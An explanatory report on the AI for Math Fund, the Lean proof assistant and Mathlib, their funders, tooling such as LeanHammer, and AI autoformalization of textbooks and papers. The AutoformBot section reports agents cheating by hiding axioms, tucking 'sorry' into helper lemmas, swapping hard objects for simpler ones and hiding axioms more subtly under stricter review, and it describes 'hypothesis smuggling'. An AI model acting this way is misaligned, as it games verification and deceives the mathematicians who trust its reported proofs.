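# The AI for Math Fund's technical priorities: Lean, autoformalization and formal verification tools

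## The fund, Lean and the organizations that maintain it

The AI for Math Fund is a grant program for open tools, datasets and research that apply AI to mathematics. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy runs it, and XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm, is its founding donor. Since December 2024 they have committed $31.5 million to it. Most of the first 29 grants involve Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check the proofs.

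Lean is not the fund's own project. Two other organizations support the language and its main mathematical library. Their money is easy to confuse with the fund's because Renaissance Philanthropy houses one of them and the founder of XTX Markets has given to both.

### What a proof assistant does

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it. A proof assistant such as Lean is software that does the logical part of that checking. The user writes definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and the software checks each step down to the axioms. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) distinguishes Lean from some programs that newcomers confuse it with. LaTeX typesets mathematics without checking it, and Mathematica does computations but is not used to build proofs. Lean is also not an AI, although an AI can write Lean code.

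Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013. Older proof assistants include Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (until recently Coq), but mathematicians now use Lean more than any of them, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

A short proof that the factorial of a natural number is always greater than zero shows the parts. It is based on an example on the Lean home page, Lean FRO's *Lean Programming Language*.

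```lean
def factorial : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 1
  | n+1 => (n + 1) * factorial n

theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < factorial n := by
  intro n
  induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The first three lines define the factorial of 0 as 1 and the factorial of n+1 as n+1 times the factorial of n. The formal statement of the theorem is between `factorial_pos` and `:=`. In English, it means "for every n, 0 is less than the factorial of n". Everything from `by` onwards is the proof.

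This proof consists of tactics, which are commands that build part of a proof automatically. `intro n` fixes an arbitrary number n. `induction n` replaces the goal with two smaller ones: show that the factorial of 0 is positive, and show that the factorial of n+1 is positive if the factorial of n is. `<;>` applies the next tactic, `grind`, to both goals. Lean FRO compares `grind`, a general-purpose automation tactic, to a whiteboard on which the program writes known facts and merges terms that turn out to be equal, while several specialized solvers work from the same board. Here, the first goal holds because 1 is greater than 0, and the second because a product of positive numbers is positive.

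The tactics produce a proof term, a (usually much longer) expression in Lean's underlying logic that spells out the inferences. That logic is a form of type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Lean accepts the proof only after its kernel, a small program at its core, checks that the term's type is the statement being proved. The kernel runs the same check whether a tactic, a person or an AI wrote the term.

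For this reason, when Lean accepts a proof, users have to trust only the kernel. `grind` is a large and complicated program that probably has bugs. But if a bug leads it to build a bad term, the kernel rejects the term and the user only loses some time. A bug in the kernel is more serious because it could let a false theorem through. In August 2026, de Moura published a postmortem of one such bug. The main defense is to have more than one kernel. Programmers have written independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself, and a bad proof that exploits a mistake in one will probably fail in another.

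Even a perfect kernel guarantees only that the proof proves the formal statement. A person still has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the gap with a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean compiles this statement without error, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

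Anyone who tried to prove the statement would notice that slip. The opposite slip is harder to catch, because a statement that is accidentally too weak may well be true and provable. Definitions matter as much as the statement does. If the code above had defined the factorial of every number to be 1, the kernel would still accept `factorial_pos` as a theorem.

### Mathlib

Almost everyone who proves theorems in Lean builds on Mathlib, its main mathematical library, instead of starting from the axioms. Someone who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for example, can cite it from the library instead of proving it again. Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student, started Mathlib with Johannes Hölzl in 2017.

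In October 2026 Hales put Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, with more than 700 contributors. Rothgang had counted 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors in August, with the caveat that Lean generates many of these entries automatically. So the counts are rough, but the growth is clear enough. van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, announced that the library had passed two million lines on October 28, 2025, which means it grew by about a quarter in the following year. (Kevin Buzzard, another maintainer, replied that he had heard over 300,000 of those lines were blank.)

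*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) estimates that Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate school mathematics and selected research topics. Large gaps remain. In November 2026, Mathlib still lacked most of the sporadic simple groups and the cycle class map, which is needed to state the Hodge conjecture. Researchers in those areas have to write the missing definitions before they can write any theorems.

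Mathlib's contributors aim for definitions that are as general as possible. The Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* explains that the library's calculus also works over the p-adic numbers and that its manifolds can be infinite-dimensional. Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, since a vector space is a special case of a module. This generality lets people reuse one theorem in many fields, but it is hard on newcomers, who have to find the general form of a familiar fact before they can use it or add to it.

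Anyone can propose an addition. Review is mandatory, and it has three stages:

- Anybody may review a proposal and mark it as approved.
- One of the library's appointed reviewers may then recommend it to the maintainers.
- A maintainer makes the final decision.

In practice the middle stage is optional, since only about a third of accepted proposals had gone through it. In August 2026 there were 28 maintainers and 32 other reviewers.

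The maintainers choose their own successors, by invitation, for renewable two-year terms. Based on the biographies in the Lean Community's *Mathlib maintainers*, five of the 28 work for the Mathlib Initiative, three for the Lean FRO and two for AI developers (Google DeepMind and Harmonic). The other 18 are at universities or public research institutes. So Mathlib, which volunteers built, now depends partly on paid staff, though most of the maintainers, who have the final say, still have other jobs.

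Mathlib's maintainers have strict standards because they commit to keeping any code they accept working indefinitely, through every later change to Lean and to the rest of Mathlib. Clumsy code makes that harder, so reviewers have to check the quality of the code even when the proof is correct. Their time therefore limits how fast the library can grow.

### Who pays for Lean and for Mathlib

The Lean FRO develops Lean's kernel, language, core tactics such as `grind`, standard library and surrounding tools. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded it in July 2023 under Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organizations. These are something between a startup and a university laboratory, and they have a fixed lifespan. After five years, which would be 2028, the Lean FRO is to become a permanent foundation like the ones behind Linux and the Rust language, according to the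 Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. In June 2026 the Lean FRO employed 20 engineers.

Donors fund Lean FRO. Simons Foundation International gave $5 million, and the organization also lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Richard Merkin Foundation and Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX Markets, among its supporters. Companies that rely on Lean have started to contribute. Harmonic, whose AI model checks its answers in Lean, announced a first gift of $300,000 in February 2026, and in July 2026 Amazon made the largest single donation the organization had received. Amazon Web Services also employs de Moura, who is Lean's chief architect and leads Lean FRO.

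The Mathlib Initiative launched in September 2025 as a program of Renaissance Philanthropy. It pays people to review contributions to Mathlib and to build the infrastructure around it. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* for its first year gave top priority to a paid editorial team of research mathematicians, chiefly to shorten the queue of contributions waiting for review. The plan also included better documentation and tools for extracting AI training data.

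The Initiative does not own or govern Mathlib. Its founders wrote in their announcement that the maintainers would continue to decide what goes into Mathlib. In Massot's thread *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (2025), Chris Hughes objected that many people would miss the distinction, since no other legal entity would have "Mathlib" in its name. The worry seems fair because, although the two are formally separate, the Initiative's director and at least four of his staff are Mathlib maintainers.

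In July 2025, XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko gave $10 million, half to the Lean FRO and half to Mathlib (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). The Lean FRO's half was for natural-language features and a better interface between formal and informal mathematics. Mathlib's half paid to start the Mathlib Initiative, which is housed in the same organization as the AI for Math Fund. Although XTX Markets is the fund's main donor, Gerko's gift is separate from the fund's $31.5 million and was made without an open call.

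### The fund's grants and how it chooses them

The fund opened for applications on December 5, 2024, with a planned $9.2 million and the mathematician Terence Tao among its advisers (Constantin, *AI for Math Fund announcement*, 2024). It drew 280 applications. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the fund awarded $18 million, nearly twice the planned sum, to 29 projects. About one application in ten succeeded, and the average grant was roughly $620,000.

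Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) then added $13.5 million, with $10.5 million for a new open round and $3 million for micro-grants and other field building. The announcement is dated March 5, 2025, but the year must be a mistake for 2026, since the text describes the winners of September 2025 and sets a deadline of March 30, 2026. The stated total of $31.5 million is this $13.5 million plus the earlier $18 million, which includes the $9.2 million from the launch.

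At its launch, the fund asked for proposals in four categories. The first was production-grade software for tasks such as autoformalization (AI translation of ordinary mathematical text into a language like Lean), finding proofs, and writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. The second was open datasets of theorems, proofs and problems. The third was field building, which covered textbooks, courses and other resources that bring people into the field. The fourth was "breakthrough ideas", meaning high-risk research with large potential benefits. Renaissance Philanthropy has since relabeled the categories twice, once to describe the 2025 winners and once for the small seed grants it introduced in 2026, but the original four are still recognizable.

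| Launch category (2024) | Themes of the 2025 portfolio | Seed-grant category (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Production-grade software | Core functionality and coverage; interaction between provers and mathematicians | Experiments with tools and infrastructure |
| Datasets | Key dataset development | Datasets and benchmarks |
| Field building | Field-building initiatives | Educational resources and events |
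| Breakthrough ideas | High-ambition moonshots | Early-stage research and prototypes |

The first row fits least well, because a seed grant pays for an experiment with a tool, which is far from production-grade software. Benchmarks were not listed in the launch call and were added later.

The 2025 projects vary widely. Leykin's team is connecting Lean to Macaulay2, a computer algebra system, while a group at the University of Cambridge is working on something much more speculative, new neural network architectures for mathematics. Most of the projects involve Lean, but the fund doesn't require it. In *AI for Math fund projects*, Morrison (2025) found that 17 of the 29 abstracts mention Lean, and expected a few more teams to use it. The University of Sheffield leads a project on tools for Isabelle, another proof assistant, with one of the larger grants, about $1 million.

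Projects in every category must be less likely to happen under business as usual and have the potential to advance the field as a whole. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* page on the winners describes work that meets the first condition as important, but not something any single academic or industry laboratory has reason to do. The Macaulay2 link is a good example because many mathematicians could use it, but it is hard to see which company would pay for it.

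The first condition depends on a guess about what others would do anyway, and AI companies have quickly changed the answer. In September 2025, when the fund announced its first grants, an AI translating a long proof into Lean still needed human help when it got stuck. A year later, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. A proposal to translate one famous proof would probably have met the condition easily in the first round but would have difficulty meeting it now. Proposals for shared infrastructure have been less affected.

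Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* page gives the terms of the 2026 round. Grants run from $100,000 to $1 million over 12 to 24 months, and individuals and teams anywhere in the world could apply. Decisions on these grants were due in August 2026. Seed grants go up to $100,000 and are open to applications all year; Technion's *Renaissance Foundation* listing gives their length as 12 months. The fund also offered students ten-week summer fellowships with the 2025 teams, with stipends of $20,000 to $30,000.

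The fund requires all code, datasets and research outputs to be open-access, with preprints in public repositories. Companies can receive grants, but they cannot keep the results private. The rule does not ensure that tools keep working after a grant ends. This is a concern with Lean because code written for one version of Mathlib may no longer compile with the next (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025, *Growing Mathlib*).

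In October 2026, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a joint effort worth $15 million in funding and resources, part of which will pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

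## Building Lean tools for mathematicians and for software verification

The fund's first launch category was "production-grade" software. Mathematicians who had no part in building a production-grade tool can install it, run it on the current version of Lean with their own definitions, and understand what went wrong when it fails. Research prototypes often do well in papers without meeting any of these conditions. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* that the strongest AI provers at the time made thousands of attempts at a single theorem and ran on infrastructure that nobody could call from inside Lean.

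### Morrison's list

On the day the fund launched, Kim Morrison posted a list of missing infrastructure in a chat thread about Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement and urged funding for tools that people would really use. Two years later, about half of the items on the list exist in some form.

| Morrison's request (December 2024) | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Premise selection (finding library facts that help with the current proof) | Built into Lean since January 2026 |
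| Hammers (tools that fill in small proof steps) | LeanHammer, released in June 2025 |
| A standard way for language models to run Lean and read the results | LeanTool, in use by mid-2025; lean-beam, in preview |
| A replacement for the Lean REPL, through which other programs run Lean, with Python bindings | Pantograph, already available in 2024; Nerodia, public but limited |
| Better tools for extracting training data | Open-source pipelines in Pantograph and LeanHammer |
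| An open library of machine-generated statements and proofs | Partly covered by two Lean FRO projects, Tau Ceti and Palomar |

Morrison also wanted a `#formalize` command, a general library for tree search, an index of unfinished proofs on GitHub, a stronger version of Plausible (Lean's counterexample finder), and datasets for training models to guess whether a statement is true. Lean FRO's roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 includes none of these, which leaves them to other teams. Pantograph's Python bindings already supported one kind of tree search when Morrison wrote the list.

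### Premise selection, worked through

Even an obvious step in Lean often requires the user to name the right facts from a library of hundreds of thousands. Premise selection means guessing those facts from the current goal. Jason Rute, who builds AI tools for Lean, replied to Morrison with the questions that anyone building a usable premise selector would have to answer: where it runs, how it handles changes to the library, which Lean versions it supports, how people call it, and what it costs.

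LeanHammer, from a team mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, is a good case to work through because its developers have answered all of them in public. (Its support came from the National Science Foundation and Convergent Research, not from the fund.) Its premise selector is a small neural network that turns the goal and each library fact into a vector. It picks the facts whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the goal's, measured by cosine similarity:

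sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Zhu and colleagues trained the network on 5.8 million pairs of goals and facts from Mathlib to score the facts used in a goal's real proof higher than other facts. LeanHammer tries the selected facts with Aesop, a search tool inside Lean, and also translates the problem for an external prover called Zipperposition. If Zipperposition finds a proof, another Lean tool uses the same facts to rebuild it in a form that Lean's kernel can check.

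The team tested LeanHammer on 500 Mathlib theorems excluded from the training data. MePo, in the table, is an older method that matches symbols without a neural network.

| Source of the facts | Needed facts found in the top 32 | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 26.3% |
| LeanHammer's largest network | 72.7% | 30.1% |
| Either of these two | | 35.9% |
| The human-written proof | | 41.0% |

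The network finds far more of the needed facts than MePo does, but LeanHammer proves only a few more theorems with it. Better premise selection alone would bring LeanHammer limited gains. Even perfect selection would leave 59% of the theorems unproved, partly because its provers don't support induction or arithmetic.

By default the network runs on the team's server, so users don't have to install a model, and a request usually takes about a second. When Zhu (2025), in *LeanHammer*, invited feedback on release day, Morrison reported repeated connection errors, and another user asked about privacy and about working on a train in Germany. Zhu replied that the server caches users' facts without linking them to anyone's identity, that anyone can host their own server, and that LeanHammer falls back on MePo, which runs locally, when it has no connection. Judging by the table, MePo is a decent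 fallback.

The server stores vectors for one tagged version of Mathlib. LeanHammer uploads any newer facts, including the user's own lemmas, and the server computes vectors for those too. This avoids retraining the network whenever Mathlib changes, but the first call in a file can take 10 to 20 seconds, and the first after a server restart about two minutes, according to LeanHammer's *premise-selection* page. The server also caps the number of uploads and drops the excess. The approach seems to work on unfamiliar material. In a test on projects outside Mathlib, LeanHammer proved 79% as many theorems as it did when given the facts from the human proofs, compared with 74% on Mathlib itself.

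Compatibility with different Lean versions caused the most trouble. The first release of LeanHammer worked properly only with Lean 4.20.0. Zhu posted a temporary version for the next Lean release within hours, but one user gave up on it after half an hour of build errors, and Morrison found that importing one component broke a Mathlib file. *The State of Lean*, a talk from January 2026, counts 12 Lean releases in 2025, so a tool that works with only one of them is out of date in about a month.

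Since then, Lean's developers have moved the general part of the job into Lean itself. Lean's documentation defines a standard interface in which a suggestion engine receives the goal and returns a list of facts, each with an estimated probability of being useful. Any team can plug in an engine, and tactics can use the results regardless of which engine produced them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.26.0* (2025) notes record that `grind` gained the ability to use these suggestions in December 2025, and that the developers renamed the feature "library suggestions" because most users had never heard of premise selection. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.27.0* (2026) notes mention a built-in engine a month later. It makes sense to have both built-in and outside engines, because a built-in engine always matches the user's version of Lean, while an outside one can use a larger model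 and improve between releases.

A LeanHammer user types `hammer` where a proof is missing. According to LeanHammer's instructions, the tool then suggests a script to replace that word, so the finished file no longer needs the server. With the built-in interface, the user types `grind +suggestions`. Lean 4.33.0, released in August 2026, has an option that makes the `try?` tactic automatically look for a proof wherever one is missing.

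The hammer takes little computing power to train and run. Training its largest network took the equivalent of 6.5 days on a single GPU, and an average run of the whole hammer took 6.6 seconds. The team hosts a server for individual use and asks people running large experiments to set up their own.

### Tools the fund paid for, and who maintains them

The link between Lean and the computer algebra system Macaulay2 is meant to let each system do what it is good at. Georgia Tech describes two parts, a built-in connection between the programs and a small language inside Lean for describing algebraic computations. Lean users could then write tactics that call Macaulay2's algorithms. For example, to show that a polynomial f is a combination of g₁ and g₂, Macaulay2 could search for h₁ and h₂ with f = h₁g₁ + h₂g₂. The search may take a long computation, but Lean would only have to check the equation,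 which is easy. Because Lean does the check, a bug in Macaulay2 could not produce a false theorem. In November 2025 all of this was still a plan, and the team hoped that the design would later work for other algebra systems.

Renaissance Philanthropy's list of winners also includes LeanAide and LeanTutor. LeanAide uses a language model to translate ordinary mathematical language into Lean and keeps the translations that Lean accepts. LeanTutor translates students' written proofs into Lean to find mistakes, then gives the students hints in plain language. Grants from the first round last up to 24 months, so some of these projects may run until late 2027.

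People worried from the start about what would happen to the tools after their grants ended. In the thread with Morrison's list, Shreyas Srinivas asked who would maintain them and how those people would get paid, adding that academic hiring gives little credit for such work. Steven Clontz suggested a journal for short papers on mathematical infrastructure, so that tenure committees would have publications to count. Leni Aniva, the main developer of Pantograph, replied that it would be maintained as long as Aniva's own research depended on it, and that others in the same Stanford laboratory could take over.

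These answers help with individual tools, but they depend on a particular person or laboratory staying interested. The history of premise selection suggests a more reliable approach, in which an outside team shows that something works and the Lean FRO adopts the part that everyone needs. But the Lean FRO's engineers still have to choose what to adopt, and a link to Macaulay2 is probably too specialized for them.

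Maintaining Lean tools takes substantial work because Lean changes in ways that break other people's code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) notes warn that a stricter rule for comparing types can make a tactic stop applying a lemma that used to work. AI may greatly reduce the work of making such repairs. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman discusses a plan for an AI-written library in which the maintainers would delete every file that breaks in an update and hope that AI agents restore it. thequantummilkman would rather leave gaps where proofs have broken and have an AI try to fill them. Neither plan would suit a tool that people rely on daily, but an agent that repairs routine breakage could let a small team support a tool for years.

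### What the Lean FRO is building

Lean FRO now plans six months at a time because its field is changing too quickly for a yearly roadmap. The main item for mathematicians in the current plan is the Workbench, a web environment for Lean that needs no installation and is being tested by external users. Lean FRO will judge the Workbench and the related publishing tools by their number of active users and by the documents published with them. These measures are a better test of a production-grade tool than a benchmark score.

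Two other projects connect Lean to AI work. AI agents use lean-beam to interact with Lean, and the plan is to turn the current preview into a stable product that comes with every copy of Lean, as users have requested. Nerodia lets Python programs call Lean code. Most AI researchers work in Python, and Lean FRO considers it unrealistic to expect them to switch.

The roadmap also covers two automation tactics, the general-purpose `grind` and `bv_decide`, which proves facts about the fixed-width binary numbers that processors use. Lean FRO wants users to be able to combine them, and wants both to fail quickly with a useful explanation instead of running until they time out. This matters more now that AI agents write so many proofs, because a clear error message gives an agent more to act on than a timeout does.

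`grind` and `bv_decide` differ in how much a user has to trust. In August 2026 the developers fixed a bug that had led `grind` to build a bad proof, which the kernel rejected. `bv_decide`, however, runs part of its check as compiled code outside the kernel, so it adds axioms of its own. Axiom, which hosts Lean tools online, therefore has its proof checker reject those axioms unless the user allows them.

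### How a mathematician verifies a paper

Mitchell Taylor, who works on partial differential equations and had little programming experience, is roughly the kind of user the fund has in mind. In the fall of 2025, Taylor took a Lean course taught by a collaborator, Jaume de Dios Pont. In February 2026, de Dios Pont suggested using language models to formalize their papers, and within a month they had formalized two joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen people in their research community have since done the same.

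The procedure that Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, recommend goes roughly like this:

1. Install Lean, a code editor and a coding agent, meaning an AI program that can edit files and run commands. Muñoz-Lahoz, in *Autoformalize your Math*, covers this for people with no serious computer experience, starting with the terminal.
2. Learn to read Lean statements, which takes much less time than learning to write proofs. About 10 hours of class time was enough for Taylor.
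3. Give the agent the paper and a basic set of prompts. These work for papers of under 150 pages that rely on nothing outside Mathlib.
4. When the code compiles, compare the final Lean statement with the theorem in the paper, and check that the agent formalized it properly.
5. Tidy the code if other people are going to read it.

The guide's first example shows what the mathematician has to read in the fourth step:

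```lean
theorem sqrt_mul_le_half_add (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

It states that for non-negative real numbers a and b, the square root of ab is at most their average. `ha` and `hb` name the two assumptions. `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning. To practice, Taylor's group asked a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and tried to spot the flawed one. Xena recommends further tests for AI-written code before anyone trusts the result.

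Taylor uses Lean during research as well as after it. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six nearly independent parts that must fit together. Verifying each part before moving on makes it safer to try something ambitious in the next.

According to the guide, getting usable results in February and March required special workflows and extra software. By November, better models had made most of that unnecessary. Lean, Mathlib and the skill of reading a formal statement kept their value over the same nine months. A grant for software built around this year's models is therefore riskier than one for something that every model needs.

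### Verifying software

Lean is also a programming language, so a program, its specification and the proof that it meets the specification can be in the same file. The factorial function from the previous section is a tiny program, and `factorial_pos`, which says that the result is always positive, is one piece of a specification for it. Lean FRO's home page has another piece, shown here without its short proof, which uses induction and `grind`:

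```lean
theorem dvd_factorial : ∀ n, ∀ k ≤ n, 0 < k → k ∣ factorial n
```

This means that every positive k up to n divides the factorial of n. Unlike testing, which checks some inputs, the proof covers all of them.

Positivity alone is too weak a specification, since a function that always returns 1 also satisfies it. Divisibility rules out that function but not one that always returns 0, because every number divides 0. A program that returns twice the factorial would still satisfy both theorems. The specification could rule it out by requiring the result to equal the product of the numbers from 1 to n.

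Larger programs have loops and variables that change, which makes direct proofs awkward. The user instead writes down what must be true before and after the program runs, and what stays true on every pass through a loop. A verification-condition generator then turns the program and these conditions into logical statements. If all the statements are true, the program meets its specification, and tactics such as `grind` and `bv_decide` can prove many of them. Lean's generator is called `mvcgen`, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026) release notes announce a faster rewrite of it. Until August 2026, Lean's logic had no definition of floating-point numbers, so little could be proved about programs that used them. Lean can now prove, for example, that 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic.

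AI agents now do some of the programming and proving. gasstationmanager (2025) used LeanTool to let Anthropic's Claude Code alternate between writing a program, testing it on many generated inputs and proving it correct. The tests can expose a wrong program before the agent spends time trying to prove it correct. Lean FRO goes further in Hex, a family of computer algebra libraries for which people write the specifications and AI agents write both the code and the proofs. Lean FRO reports that the results already compete with the best unverified software. If Hex keeps growing, it may replace some uses of the Macaulay2 link, though Macaulay2 has been in development for much longer.

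### Does the fund help or harm AI safety?

When Renaissance Philanthropy's launch announcement appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about the risks of advanced AI, one commenter questioned whether anyone should want AI to get better at mathematics. A supporter replied that such tools are critical for "guaranteed safe AI", in which an AI system would come with a proof that its behavior meets a formal safety specification. The supporter accepted that the work has risks but thought it better than most spending on general AI capabilities.

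One of the critics' two main arguments was that better mathematical AI could speed up automated AI research and cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The supporter thought this plausible but considered programming ability a bigger factor. The other argument was that guaranteed safe AI is too speculative to count for much, while the fund would certainly draw mathematically talented people into AI capabilities work. The supporter answered that engineers already use closely related methods to check real systems, and challenged the critic to name a less speculative plan for controlling superintelligent AI. The critic wanted to build the safety guarantees first and add AI capabilities when they arrived. The supporter said this was the plan, but that it needed some advances in capabilities to work.

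The critics' first worry had some basis. In the announcement, Renaissance Philanthropy's chief executive, Tom Kalil, listed "the reasoning capability of AI systems" among the things the fund could advance. But the fund has probably had little effect on the pace of AI. AI companies have improved their models' mathematical ability with far larger budgets, and they would have done so without the fund.

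That progress also weakens the supporter's last reply. The capabilities now largely exist, so the safety case for the fund depends on the other half of the plan, the specifications and the tools for checking them. The case is strong for ordinary software, because AI now writes a lot of code that people have no time to read. It is much weaker for the behavior of an advanced AI system in the world. As the factorial function shows, a specification can easily miss something even for a three-line program, and nobody knows how to write one for "does not harm people".

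## Translating mathematics into Lean with AI

A single coding agent with a basic set of prompts can now formalize many research papers. Textbooks are harder because they contain hundreds of theorems that depend on each other, and formalizing them requires many agents to work at once without interfering with each other's work.

The AI for Math Fund supports an autoformalization project at EPFL, a Swiss university. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Document-Level Autoformalization* describes a plan for open-source tools that translate whole mathematical documents into Lean. One of the project's leaders is Maryna Viazovska, who won a Fields Medal for working out the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions.

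Rammal, Patel and colleagues at Meta used a system called AutoformBot to translate mathematics from 26 open-access textbooks into Lean (*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, 2026). It produced more than 45,000 declarations (named definitions, theorems and so on).

### From a textbook to Lean code

The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Split the text into a dependency plan. Lean users call this a blueprint. It lists each definition and theorem along with the earlier ones it needs. EPFL is basing its tools on blueprints. AutoformBot has a planning agent that builds a similar graph, so if theorem B uses definition A, no agent starts on B until A is finished.
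2. Look for the definitions in Mathlib and write the missing ones.
3. Write the formal statement of each theorem, with the same assumptions and the full conclusion of the original.
4. Prove the statements. An agent writes an attempt, runs it in Lean, reads the errors and tries again. AutoformBot can set several agents racing on the same theorem. When an attempt fails, another agent writes down the lessons, and the next agent has to read them before starting.
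5. Audit the statements. Lean cannot do this because it has no access to what the textbook's author meant. AutoformBot has three language models grade each statement against the book.
6. Prepare the code for reuse by removing duplicates, generalizing theorems and following Mathlib's conventions. AutoformBot is weakest here, since it formalized each book in isolation.

AutoformBot ran mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, for about a week per book and with very little human help. Its success varied a lot between subjects:

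| Textbook | Statements formalized | Lines of Lean | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 | 2,224 | 586 |
| Number Theory I | 460 of 576 | 54,760 | 15,424 |
| Algebraic Topology I | 110 of 171 | 20,143 | 10,323 |
| Lie Groups | 74 of 185 | 50,594 | 45,384 |
| All 26 books | 2,855 of 4,007 | 483,918 | 183,157 |

Tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, are the usual measure of what a run costs. Each successful statement in the Lie groups book took about 180 times as many tokens as one in real analysis. Missing definitions probably explain most of the difference. Mathlib already covers basic real analysis, so the agents needed only about 13 lines per statement there, compared with nearly 700 for Lie groups.

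The overall success rate of 71% slightly overstates the agents' success. If a theorem's proof relies on a lemma from the same book that the agents failed to prove, Rammal and colleagues count the lemma as a failure but the theorem as a success.

They also removed parts of the system to test which mattered, using a combinatorics book with 39 statements. With the same budget for each version, the full system formalized 77% of the statements. This fell to 64% without the agent that plans and replans the work, 57% without the agent that records lessons from failures, and 51% without the agent that audits the code after each addition. All three agents seem to help, but their ranking could easily change because the book is so small. The choice of language model made a bigger difference. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 92% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%.

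The agents also cheated. Some hid axioms deep in the code, or put a `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) in a helper lemma where a reviewer might not look. Others replaced a difficult object such as a manifold with a much simpler one, so every later theorem about manifolds was really about the simpler object. Stricter review reduced the cheating, but the agents then hid their axioms more subtly. AutoformBot therefore traces everything a theorem depends on rather than inspecting only the theorem.

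### How an accepted proof can prove the wrong theorem

The kernel cannot catch a mistake in the formal statement. The flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem on Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, went wrong because it let a, b and c be 0, which belongs to `ℕ`, Lean's type of natural numbers. The repair is to add the conditions `0 < a`, `0 < b` and `0 < c`:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → n ≥ 3 →
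    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that the formal statement Anthropic's AI proved in 2026 has the same three extra assumptions, that a, b and c are nonzero. The conditions on a and b are essential, because 0ⁿ + bⁿ = bⁿ. The condition on c is redundant, since two positive powers can't add up to zero, but it does no harm.

Allowing zero made the theorem impossible to prove. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, and this is an extreme case:

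```lean
theorem flt (h : FermatsLastTheorem) : FermatsLastTheorem := h
```

Lean accepts this immediately, but it only means that if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, then Fermat's Last Theorem is true. The assumption is easy to spot here, but an agent can hide it inside a definition with a harmless-sounding name. Rammal and colleagues call this "hypothesis smuggling", and AutoformBot checks for it. AutoformBot also checks for theorems that are too narrow, such as a result that should cover all groups but that an agent has proved only for one simple family.

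### How much a person has to read

How much a person must audit depends on the definitions in the statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Anthropic's proof is 13 million lines long and uses 29,511 intermediate theorems, but the statement involves only natural numbers, addition and powers, which Mathlib already defines. A person who reads Lean can check the statement in a minute or two and leave the proof to Lean's kernel.

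The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to audit. This theorem lists all the building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. According to Buzzard, the file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code from over 900 files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions a person would have to check. When Buzzard wrote about it in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups.

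Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If one of the definitions had left out a real group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that let in too many groups, which would make the theorem easier to prove, so somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines.

Even without a proof, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

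The first thing to check in a large release is whether the Lean code states the right theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, so the code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main results, though a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume it does. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

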